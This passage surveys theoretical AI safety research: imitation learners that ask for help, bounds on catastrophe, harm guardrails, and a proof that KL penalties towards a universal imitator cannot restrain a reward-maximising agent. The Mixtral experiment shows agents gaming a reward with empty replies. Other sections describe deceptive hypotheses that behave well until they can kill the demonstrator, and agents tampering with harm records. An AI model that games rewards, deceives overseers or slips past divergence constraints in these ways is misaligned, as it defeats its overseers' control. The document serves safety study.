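with the sum running over all steps of an endless run. The proof starts with a predictor that watches every action and averages only the n leading hypotheses. Its squared errors have an expected total of at most 6/w(μ) + 3, for every n. Adding one more hypothesis to the average moves it in proportion to that hypothesis's share, which is at least α for a member of the top set. If the averages with and without the hypothesis are both accurate, its own error can be only about 1/α times larger. Squaring this gives a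 factor of 1/α², and adding up at most 1/α hypotheses gives 1/α³.

The members of the top set therefore come to agree with μ and with one another, so their disagreement θ becomes small. But the imitator learns only when it queries, which it does with probability θ, so the bound is on the sum of θ³ rather than the sum of θ².

The imitator may keep querying forever, but less and less often. The expected number of queries over t steps is at most S^(1/3) · t^(2/3), so making a run a thousand times longer raises this bound only a hundredfold.

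The other results follow from this one. While μ is in the top set, every m(a) is at or below μ(a), so the gaps between them add up to exactly θ. Given that μ never leaves, this yields

expected Σ ( Σ |m(a) − μ(a)| )³ ≤ S / (1 − α/w(μ)),

where the inner sum is over actions and the outer one over steps. The imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

The KL divergence at each step is at most ln(1 + θ), which is at most θ. If we again assume that μ stays in the top set, then over t steps

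KL(imitator||demonstrator) ≤ S^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w(μ))² + ln( 1 / (1 − α/w(μ)) ).

This is the direction that matters for safety, whereas the convergence theorem and Ortega's coin-flip theorem limit only the opposite one. The bound grows more slowly than t, so the average divergence per step goes to zero.

The last theorem concerns any event B within the first t steps. Let q be its probability when the demonstrator acts throughout, and let p be the probability that it happens under the imitator while μ stays in the top set. The proof shows that

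p ≤ q · exp( (t² · S / p)^(1/3) ).

Since p appears on both sides, Cohen and colleagues solve for it and find that, for very small q, the limit on p shrinks roughly as 1/(ln(1/q))³. So an event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. The limit on p shrinks slowly because the number of queries is limited only on average, and an improbable event could consist of exactly those runs in which the imitator queries far more than usual.

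These limits are loose in the two-hypothesis example, where S is about 93 million but the actual sum of θ³ is about 1.6. Over 100 steps, the event theorem guarantees a probability below 1 percent only if the demonstrator's probability is below about 10^(−19,600). The limit α/w(μ) on impossible actions is much more useful, because it doesn't contain S.

### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on the travel agency described earlier. Each of the three clients wants each of four restaurant features with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible demonstrators. A client quits once the recommendations favour some other set of preferences by more than 100 to 1. The designers set α to 10⁻¹⁴.

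In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the employee 487 times on average, plus or minus about 53, and no client quit. A client asks for a recommendation on about three of every eight steps, so the employee made only about 4 percent of the recommendations.

The imitator was still cautious after a thousand steps of one run. For one possible recommendation to the second client, the models in the top set gave probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444. The imitator used the lowest, 0.111, which was half the probability given by the best-supported model.

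The theorems imply that if all the models start with equal weight, the chance that the true one ever leaves the top set is at most 531,441 · 10⁻¹⁴, or about one in 190 million. But with 17 possible actions, S is about 2 · 10⁵⁰, so the limit on the number of queries falls below the number of steps only after about that many steps.

A rough calculation explains why the imitator needed so few queries. Suppose a rival model gives a feature a probability of 2/3 when the correct figure is 1/3. Each answer from the employee puts that rival an average of a third of a bit further behind the truth. The rival leaves the top set once it is about 47 bits behind, because 10⁻¹⁴ is about 2⁻⁴⁷. That takes about 140 queries per client, or 420 for all three. The actual number is somewhat higher because the imitator must keep querying until the slowest of a client's four features is settled.

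In this simulation, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, while the theorem allows for growth with the cube of 1/α. Every wrong model in the simulation makes wrong forecasts at nearly every request from at least one client, so the evidence against it builds up quickly. The theorem also has to cover wrong models that forecast perfectly for years and then start to err, each at a different time.

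### Rivals that depart one at a time

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave an example in which such rivals make frequent queries unavoidable. The imitator has N equally weighted hypotheses about a person, and only one is correct. It faces N decisions, each of which could end in catastrophe. At all but one, a single wrong hypothesis predicts a different action from the rest. At the remaining decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action, and only the correct one predicts a different action.

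At each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and the imitator can't tell whether that hypothesis is right, so it has to ask about all N decisions. Since the correct hypothesis started with weight 1/N, the number of queries is about 1/w(μ). Cohen pointed out that some wrong hypotheses would be ruled out earlier, but agreed with the conclusion. For a demonstrator with a 1,000-bit program, this means about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ queries. By the convergence theorem, a predictor that only watches such a demonstrator has a total error of at most 693 nats.

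The proven limit is worse. Because α must be below w(μ), S grows at least as fast as 1/w(μ)⁴, or about 10¹²⁰⁴ for the same demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the fourth power is necessary. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, so that μ has a larger weight when the imitator takes over. This works if most rival models make wrong forecasts early, but not if their errors come only later.

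Christiano also asked what it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's. He expected this to require at least about 1/ε queries. Cohen thought the method could achieve this but had not proved it. He was 75 percent confident that the weakness lay in the proof, not the algorithm.

In practice, the number of queries depends on how many hypotheses resemble the ones in Christiano's example. Cohen considered the example far-fetched for ordinary wrong hypotheses. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the rivals that outweigh the true hypothesis μ will probably have predicted something else. As long as each observation removes half of them, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(μ). The rivals left after that are those that could predict correctly but deliberately make wrong predictions. The number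 of further queries depends on the ratio of these misleading hypotheses' weight to that of μ, which Christiano feared could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

They also disagreed about when the misleading hypotheses would depart. One query removes all those that depart at the same step, so they use up many queries only if they depart at different steps. Cohen argued that the reasoners behind each hypothesis would have no incentive to spread out, because that would use up the demonstrator's patience for the benefit of others. Christiano replied that competent reasoners would avoid departing when they expected a query. He argued that if there are a billion such hypotheses and the demonstrator will answer only a billion queries, the loss would be at least as bad as the billionth-best opportunity for harm.

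### Kosoy's voting rule

One dissenting hypothesis can make Cohen's imitator query, however little weight it has within the top set. In the same discussion, Kosoy sketched a rule that ignores small minorities. It assumes two actions, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. It also requires knowing in advance a lower bound δ on the demonstrator's prior weight and an upper bound ε on the total weight of the misleading hypotheses.

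The imitator discards every hypothesis whose weight is below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0, and of those that predict 1. It takes the action with the larger total if the lead is more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks for help. Misleading hypotheses alone can't produce a lead of more than ε, so an imitator with such a lead takes the same action it would have taken without them.

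When the total surviving weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only if the vote is nearly even, and the answer removes about half the weight. This can happen about log₂(1/ε) times. Later, each query still removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so there can be only about ε/δ further queries. The total is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If μ has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the misleading hypotheses together have a million times that weight, the imitator needs about a million queries. If they have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of μ, it needs about 2¹⁰⁰ queries, which is too many for the rule to be useful.

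Christiano accepted that this settles the number of queries for a Bayesian predictor of a deterministic person. He guessed that a person who acts randomly would require about ε²/δ² queries, because a misleading hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly at many steps. Cohen also warned that errors can shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit, which can't happen when each forecast is either right or wrong.

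The sketch also assumes that a predictor with no misleading hypotheses is safe, and that asking for help is always safe. One commenter in the discussion objects to an assumption similar to the first, arguing that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one came from a different harmless hypothesis. The second assumption can fail too, for example when a car stops halfway through a turn to wait for an answer.

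### Choosing α, and who acts

All these guarantees assume that μ is among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many real settings. They also give no general advice on estimating w(μ), which a designer needs to choose α.

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* showed what can happen if α is too large, using an example with 10¹⁰ equally weighted hypotheses. All but one describe agents that behave well until they can safely kill the demonstrator. The hypotheses make identical predictions until then, so their weights stay equal. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10⁴ of them and almost certainly leaves out the true one, in which case the imitator kills the demonstrator without querying first. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the top set includes every hypothesis, and the true one triggers a query in time.

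The event and KL theorems also require a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The world must respond to an action the same way whoever chose it, and the demonstrator's behaviour must not depend on who acted earlier. A client who leaves after learning that a machine picked the restaurant would violate this condition. The boxes with a prize and a frog would violate it too, because the result depends on who chooses. The theorems don't cover harm that the computation itself causes, for example if running a hypothesis had physical side effects outside the computer.

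### From imitation to a limit on harm

The same top set can also limit the probability of harm when there is nobody to imitate. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider theories of how the world works. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

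true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any theory in the top set.

The true theory is very likely to stay in the top set, for the same reason that μ does in the imitation setting. As long as it does, the highest estimate from any theory in the set can't be below the true theory's estimate. A guardrail can therefore block any action whose highest estimate exceeds a chosen threshold.

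Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An unknown ten-bit string, one of 1,024 possibilities, determines how well each arm pays. The machine explodes if a single payout is too high, which puts the agent's reward in conflict with its safety. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 plays, the guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions, and the agent often died. With middling values, the guardrail did about as well as a simple one that averaged over all the theories.

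For the theorem to hold with 95 percent probability in this setting, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The guardrail allows very little when α is near values this low. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem, because simple theories that wrongly predict harm from harmless actions may fit any amount of data. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help. Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't make a whole run safe. If every play carries a 10 percent risk of an explosion, the chance of one within 25 plays is 93 percent.

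The guardrail can in principle also prevent tampering with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records it. They fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the record, so we can't tell from earlier data which is correct. If α is small enough, both are very likely to be in the top set. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering is harm under the correct theory.

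### Results under different assumptions

Several newer results get much smaller bounds by changing the problem. None of them improves the fourth power for a Bayesian imitator with a single history.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior with the assumption that the harm from copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, but it queries the mentor if the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation. An unfamiliar action therefore triggers a query, however well the rule behind it has predicted so far.

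They prove that similarity isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, any algorithm whose share of queries goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof makes the mentor's rule more complicated as the run gets longer, so there is always too much left to learn. If the mentor's rule comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of queries can both go to zero. Both fall slowly when situations have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, the number of queries over T steps grows as T^(41/42), which is about 720,000 for a million steps, before constants and logarithms.

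*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to an agent that must also earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Without any resets, the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero. The shortfall is measured against the mentor, with both starting from the same point and each following its own path, so an agent that ruins its prospects early can't count as successful for doing its best afterwards. Ortega's theorem doesn't include this comparison.

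*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) drops learning and starts with k fixed models, of which s are safe. The algorithm draws an output from the average of the models. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the mean of all k. After R rejections it abstains. With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the minimum rule. In the example with the steady and loose hypotheses, it would return A with probability 0.6, return B with probability 0.1, and abstain with probability 0.3. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. This limit doesn't depend on prior weights, but someone has to supply a set of models that includes safe ones.

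*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) comes closest to removing the dependence on 1/w(μ). Its imitator learns from recorded runs in one environment and must act in another, where it has seen the situations the demonstrator reached but not the demonstrator's actions. The imitator follows one hypothesis that fits the recordings, compares it at each step with a few others, called validators, and stops permanently at the first disagreement.

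A small number of validators is enough because of symmetry. If we draw K validators and one further hypothesis at random from the same distribution, each of the K + 1 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the imitator. So the chance that the further hypothesis disagrees before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1), no matter how many hypotheses there are or how long the run is. A game-theoretic argument extends this to every hypothesis that fits the recordings, including the demonstrator's.

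For deterministic demonstrators, Goel and colleagues show that the rate of needless stops and the extra cost before stopping both shrink roughly as √(ln N / n), where N is the number of hypotheses and n is the number of recorded runs in each environment. If the total cost of a run is at most 1, then with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses and a million runs this is about 2.6 percent, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. Cohen's limit for a demonstrator of that complexity has more than a thousand digits.

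The difference comes largely from the repeated runs. If a rival hypothesis agrees with the demonstrator in a million independent runs, it will probably agree in the next. Christiano's example has only one run, and each wrong hypothesis can first disagree with the demonstrator at a moment that has never occurred before. The result also doesn't count what happens after the imitator stops, which could matter a lot for a car on a motorway.

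## Does staying close to an imitator restrain a reward-maximising agent?

A perfect imitator does only as well as its demonstrator. Developers who want better performance usually train the imitator further with reinforcement learning, which changes its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. The reward rarely captures exactly what they want, so they often add a penalty that grows as the system diverges from the original imitator. Cohen and colleagues (2024, published 2025) prove that this penalty can fail when the imitator is a universal mixture. The mixture assigns a small probability to many things the demonstrator would never do, and an agent that searches for reward can find one of them and make it likely.

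### Why developers penalise divergence

Most practical examples are language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer first trains a base model to predict human text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

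*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually maximise

expected r(y) − β · KL(π||base),

where r(y) is the score of answer y, π is the policy in training (the rule that gives each answer its probability), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The base is often a model that has already trained on example answers, so it is still an imitator.

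This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

base(y) · exp( r(y) / β ).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the base towards high reward. The forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* treats the formula as a case of Bayes' rule, with the base as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

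Suppose one answer exploits an error in the reward model. The base gives it a probability of one in a million, and it scores one point more than every other answer. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the trained model gives this answer about 2 percent of the time. With β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, and the model gives it 99.8 percent of the time. An answer with a base probability of exactly 0 would stay at 0 whatever its reward.

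### If the base were the demonstrator

Suppose the base policy is the demonstrator μ itself, and the agent must keep KL(π||μ) below a fixed limit over the whole run. The agent then can't do anything the demonstrator would never do, because that would make the divergence infinite.

The limit is less strict for things the demonstrator would do rarely. Raising an event's probability from q to 1 requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/q) nats, so an agent limited to 10 nats can guarantee an event only if the demonstrator would cause it at least once in about 22,000 runs. The agent can still make rarer events much more likely without guaranteeing them. With a limit of 1 nat, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 6 percent.

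In practice, developers have an imitator ξ instead of the demonstrator μ. Learning makes KL(μ||ξ) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π||ξ) small, but these do not guarantee that π is close to μ, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do obey it, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin. The demonstrator never chooses heads. The imitator chooses heads with probability ε/2, where ε is any positive number up to 1, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then

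KL(demonstrator||imitator) = ln( 1 / (1 − ε/2) ) ≤ ε

KL(agent||imitator) = 0

KL(agent||demonstrator) = ∞.

If an imitator chooses heads 1 percent of the time, an agent rewarded for heads can choose heads about 3.5 percent of the time within a KL budget of 0.02 nats.

### Programs that change when something new happens

The coin example shows that a gap is possible, and Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper proves that a universal mixture always leaves one when something simple happens for the first time.

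Let E be an event that a short program can detect, such as "the year is 2040" or "the record has reached its millionth step". E is unprecedented if it has not happened in the history so far. We can combine any program s in the mixture with a planner to make a new program s′, which does exactly what s does until E happens. From then on, s′ searches for the actions that earn the most reward and takes them.

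The splice doesn't need many bits. It has to describe E, the reward function U and a target u for the expected reward, so that the planner knows when its plan is good enough. A fixed number of bits, d, joins the pieces together. The plan itself may be extremely complicated, but a planner that tries every possibility is a short program, and the universal prior ignores how long it runs. So s′ is longer than s by at most about

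Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits,

and its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.

The two programs make the same forecasts until E, so the history can't change their relative weights. We can splice every program in the mixture in this way. The original programs' posterior weights add up to 1, so the spliced programs' weights add up to at least 2^(−Δ) when E happens. All the spliced programs then follow the same reward-maximising policy, π*. For any sequence of later actions, this gives

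ξ(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π*(actions).

The ratio of π* to ξ is therefore never more than 2^Δ, and

KL(π*||ξ) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats.

This limit applies to everything the agent does after E, however long the run and however bizarre its actions. The argument depends only on the definition of the prior, not on the disputed premises about simulated civilisations.

Divergence adds up step by step, so an agent that copies the imitator until E happens still has its whole budget at that point. Waiting is a good strategy unless the reward requires urgent action. The agent may also be able to cause an unprecedented event itself, though any unusual actions this takes would use some of the budget.

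Nobody can compute ξ, so Cohen and colleagues also define the constraint for computable approximations. As the approximations improve and the agent plans for longer, the constraint becomes as weak as the theorem allows.

### A 60-bit example

Suppose the splice takes 60 bits: 15 for the event, 20 for the reward function, 20 for the target and 5 for the join. The imitator gives the reward-maximising policy a weight of at least 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. If this is the only source of such behaviour, someone who samples from the imitator will almost certainly never see it. But an agent can follow the policy with probability 1 while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator to at most 60 · ln 2, or about 41.6 nats.

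The paper's theorem divides the number of bits by log 2 instead of multiplying. If the logarithm is base 2, log 2 is 1 and the limit is 60 bits, which is correct. If it is natural, the formula gives 86.6 nats, about twice the correct 41.6. The theorem is true either way, because the higher figure is still a valid upper limit, but the agent's actual divergence from the imitator is lower than 86.6 nats would suggest.

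Most of the KL divergence from the imitator comes from the first few actions. Suppose the ordinary programs give each reward-maximising action probability 1/1,000. The first six of these actions together add about 41 nats. By then the spliced programs hold almost half the posterior weight, because they predicted all six. The seventh action adds 0.8 nats, and the rest add almost nothing.

A penalty works no better than a budget here. With β = 0.1, the penalty for the whole change of behaviour is 4.16 units of reward. If the agent gains 0.001 units per step from the change, its total gain equals the penalty after 4,160 steps. A budget smaller than 41.6 nats reduces how often the agent misbehaves. With 10 nats, the agent can follow the reward-maximising policy in about 25 percent of runs and copy the imitator in the rest.

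The agent's total divergence from the imitator stops rising only because the imitator treats the agent's actions as evidence about the demonstrator. If it updated on the demonstrator's actions alone, the spliced programs would keep their tiny weight, and the divergence might grow by up to 41.6 nats at every step. A language model resembles the imitator that updates on the agent's actions, because it predicts each token from all the text before it, including text the agent has just written.

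### Why more data barely helps

More demonstrations rule out the spliced programs whose event has already passed, but those waiting for a later event have made no mistakes.

The agent's divergence from the imitator therefore depends on how complex the remaining unprecedented events are. According to Proposition 2 in the 2024 paper, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the events "the record has reached step T", which take about K(T) bits to describe. It works because there is always another simple T ahead, as with the mixture's late errors.

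The simplest event may be extremely far away, but simple ones also occur fairly soon. For example, there is always a power of two between any number and its double. After a million steps, the next power is 2²⁰, and after a trillion it is 2⁴⁰. Writing the exponent 40 takes only about one bit more than writing 20.

The target u adds slightly more to the program's length, because the proof scales the target by the probability of the history so far, and the program must encode roughly how small that probability is. The number of bits this takes grows at most roughly logarithmically with the history's length. Going from a million steps to a trillion gives the imitator a million times as much data, but might add only 20 bits, which would raise the agent's divergence from the imitator by about 14 nats.

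### Why not use another measure of distance?

One alternative is to limit total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of histories. Cohen and colleagues prove that this does worse. If this is the only constraint, the agent makes an action more likely than the base policy does only if that action maximises expected reward.

This holds even if the base is the demonstrator. With a limit of 0.01, the agent can move 1 percent of its probability from ordinary behaviour to the reward-maximising plan, so in 1 percent of runs it can do something the demonstrator would never do. A limit on KL(agent||demonstrator) would rule this out.

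### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model from late 2023 that is much weaker than today's models. They set up conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the agent wrote the teacher's by adjusting Mixtral's next-token probabilities. A small model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

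A fixed penalty per token did not work well. The agent ignored a weak penalty once it found a good enough strategy, and it never learned under a strong one. The researchers therefore gave the agent a total KL budget for each conversation and built the network so that the agent couldn't exceed that budget. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

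The agents learned to send empty messages. When the teacher sent one, the student tended to send one back, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Empty messages use few tokens, so many of these rewards fit into one conversation. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing used less of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for that switch or for guaranteeing empty replies, but they used almost all of it trying to get them, with moderate success.

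GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that the agent with the larger budget won, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

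The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. Developers who monitor the average per token could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations. If they are right, the agents were probably more than 10 nats away from the people who wrote the training text, even when they were within 10 nats of Mixtral. Their guess is plausible, but nobody counted the conversations to check it.

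The experiment does not test one important premise of the theorem, that policies close to the maximum reward have short descriptions because a program can search for them. Silence has a short description regardless of the reward it earns. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian mixture, and the agents did not wait for an unprecedented event. The runs do support the narrower claim that reward training can find a simple behaviour that the base model rarely shows, which the agent is penalised for starting but can then continue with little further penalty.

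### Do developers still use the penalty?

Cutting-edge language models are no longer all agents with a KL penalty towards a predictive base, as the 2024 paper described those of its time. *Magistral* (2025) explains that Mistral removed the penalty from the training of its reasoning model because the model diverged substantially from the base anyway and keeping a copy of the base used computing power. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice and reports that it didn't cause over-optimisation, where more training on a flawed reward makes the results worse. Olmo's training relies heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and these may be harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

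Others have kept some form of the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a corrected way to estimate it, but finds that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *ARMOR* (2026) still calls the penalty the standard defence against over-optimisation, but reports that ordinary penalties leave the model with too narrow a range of answers and that strong ones suppress the exploration it needs to learn. These accounts mostly concern openly released models, because the companies with the strongest closed models publish less about their training.

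Some developers keep the penalty but change the base. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaced the base with a recent copy of the model being trained, because the penalty gradually came to dominate training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that such resets work better than a fixed penalty or one that weakens on a schedule. It explains that resets keep the model near answers that the reward model scores accurately.

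Resetting the base, by making the trained agent the new base, weakens any guarantee relative to the original. Suppose an event has a probability of e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion, under the original base. Making it certain requires a KL divergence of 30 nats from that base. An agent limited to 10 nats can raise the probability to about 36 percent. If the developer then makes this agent the new base, raising the probability from there to 100 percent takes only about one more nat.

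KL divergence can also be used to merge models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models with reinforcement learning, then merging more than ten of them into a final model by minimising its divergence from each. This pulls the final model towards systems already trained for reward, so it would pick up their bad behaviour along with their skills.

Theorem 1 still applies if the penalty is dropped, because an agent with no constraint is at least as free as one with a weak constraint. It is less clear whether the constraint was ever important for safety. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a question on LessWrong, notes that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score well, while language models seem to do so less. One possible reason is that modern training methods limit how much each update changes the policy. But many of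 these methods measure the change from the previous version, so a long series of small updates can still add up to a large change.

According to one reply to that question, the penalty works mainly at the level of sentences. It keeps the text natural, but a model can still write fluent paragraphs concluding that it should cheat. The theorem supports this, since switching plans may require only a few improbable tokens. One reader of the 2024 paper suggested checking for unusual behaviour at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. A summary of the silent teacher's lessons would probably look odd, but nobody has shown that a summary of every harmful plan would.

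### A base that never exceeds the demonstrator

Cohen and colleagues propose to replace the base with m, the minimum probabilities that the querying imitator from the previous section uses. These never exceed the demonstrator's own while μ is in the top set. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for every policy π,

KL(π||m) ≥ KL(π||μ).

An agent within 10 nats of m is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and it gains nothing from the spliced programs. As before, the guarantee very likely holds for the whole run if α is small enough. The paper sums up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

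The probabilities in m usually add up to less than 1, so an agent that always acts uses up some of its budget at every step. In the earlier example with the steady and loose hypotheses, they add up to 0.7. The agent then diverges from m by at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, per step, and would use up a budget of 10 nats in 28 steps. If no action is possible under every hypothesis in the top set, every probability in m is 0 and any action would exceed the budget. The agent must therefore be free to ask the demonstrator for help instead of acting.

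No one knows how to compute a good approximation to m for a large model. An obvious candidate is to train several networks separately and take the lowest probability that any of them gives to each action. Cohen and colleagues consider this a possible step but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses. If every network makes the same mistake, taking the minimum does not correct it. Cohen and colleagues have not tested the proposal in experiments.

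Staying close to the demonstrator also limits what the agent can achieve. One reader objected that the plan works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. Another replied that if we can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first reader answered that rewards extrapolate further, because someone can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to develop one.

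The KL budget leaves some room to improve on the demonstrator. With 10 nats, an agent can behave as the demonstrator would in the best of every 22,000 runs. Cohen and colleagues accept that the budget rules out the highest levels of performance, and they aim for an agent that is somewhat better than people and not catastrophic.

A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* raises a more basic objection, that staying close to the original distribution is something of a hack and it would be better to describe what we want more accurately and optimise that. This would be preferable if we could do it, but developers use the penalty because their descriptions contain errors they haven't found.

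### Giving up control when something new happens

An agent can also be cautious about new events without staying close to an imitator. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximises expected reward almost all the time but hands control to a trusted mentor when its prospects look bad. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent used to good rewards therefore believes it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

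The spliced programs now work in the designer's favour. For any simple event E, the agent's mixture contains models of the world in which everything is normal until E and every later reward is −L. If these models have a total weight of 2^(−Δ), the expected value of any plan that triggers E is at most

1 − 2^(−Δ) · (L + 1).

The mentor takes over whenever the value of the best available plan falls to −1 or lower. If L is at least about 2^(Δ+1), a plan that starts by triggering E always falls below this threshold, so the agent never carries it out. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising part of the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so.

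They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. To learn from the mentors, the agent also hands them control at random times. The chance of starting such a period at step t is t^(−1/3), and later periods are slowly made longer. If the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, the mentors act under this schedule roughly 70 percent of the time around step one million, 26 percent around step one billion and 4 percent around step one trillion.

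Protecting against more complicated events makes the performance guarantee much weaker. For a 60-bit splice, L would have to be about 2 · 10¹⁸, and the limit on the agent's total squared shortfall contains a term proportional to L³, which is about 10⁵⁵. The true environment must also be among the agent's hypotheses, and nobody can compute the ideal agent exactly. The safety theorem covers only the first time an event happens, so once a mentor has triggered it, even by accident, the theorem gives no protection against the agent doing the same.

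## What if the demonstrator is outside the hypotheses, or the ideal cannot be computed?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the demonstrator is one of the hypotheses. Solomonoff included every program as a hypothesis, which makes this as likely as possible but means that no computer can calculate the forecasts. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that this trade-off is unavoidable.

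### Putnam's diagonal argument

With two possible actions, A and B, we can take any predictor that a computer can run and build a computable sequence in which it never gives the correct next action a probability above 1/2. At each step, we run the predictor on the history so far and choose the action it gives the lower probability, or A if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because a computer can carry out this procedure.

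The predictor therefore loses at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats, at every step. The program for the sequence consists mostly of a copy of the predictor's program, so it is only slightly longer. If the predictor's program is 10,000 bits long and the sequence's is 10,100, the universal mixture loses at most about 7,000 nats over the entire infinite sequence. The computable predictor loses at least that much in the first 10,100 steps, and its loss keeps growing after that.

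Putnam aimed the argument at Carnap's inductive logic. In Sterkenburg's restatement, no computable method can detect every computable pattern. Other theories of learning have similar limits. *Computable Universal Online Learning* proves that, when a learner must make only finitely many mistakes in a series of yes-or-no predictions, some classes of hypotheses are learnable in principle but not by any computer program.

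A demonstrator could produce Putnam's sequence only by working out what the imitator forecasts and doing the opposite. Most people being imitated have neither the means nor the wish to do this, so the argument mainly limits claims of universality.

### Why semimeasures do not escape it

In Levin's framework, the semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below form a class that contains its own universal mixture, ξ. Sterkenburg argues that this does not provide a universal and nearly computable predictor, because the forecasts are harder to compute than the mixture. A forecast is the ratio ξ(xb)/ξ(x). Estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise towards their true values, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall.

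A second diagonal argument proves that no other program can approximate the forecasts from below either. Suppose one could. We write A's and let the program improve its estimates until, after some number of A's, its estimate for another A passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because "always A" is computable and the mixture learns it. Since the estimates only rise, the true forecast is above 1/2 as well. We then write B, return to writing A's until the estimate passes 1/2 again, write another B, and so on. The sequence is computable, but the mixture gives B a probability below 1/2 at infinitely many places where B occurs, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

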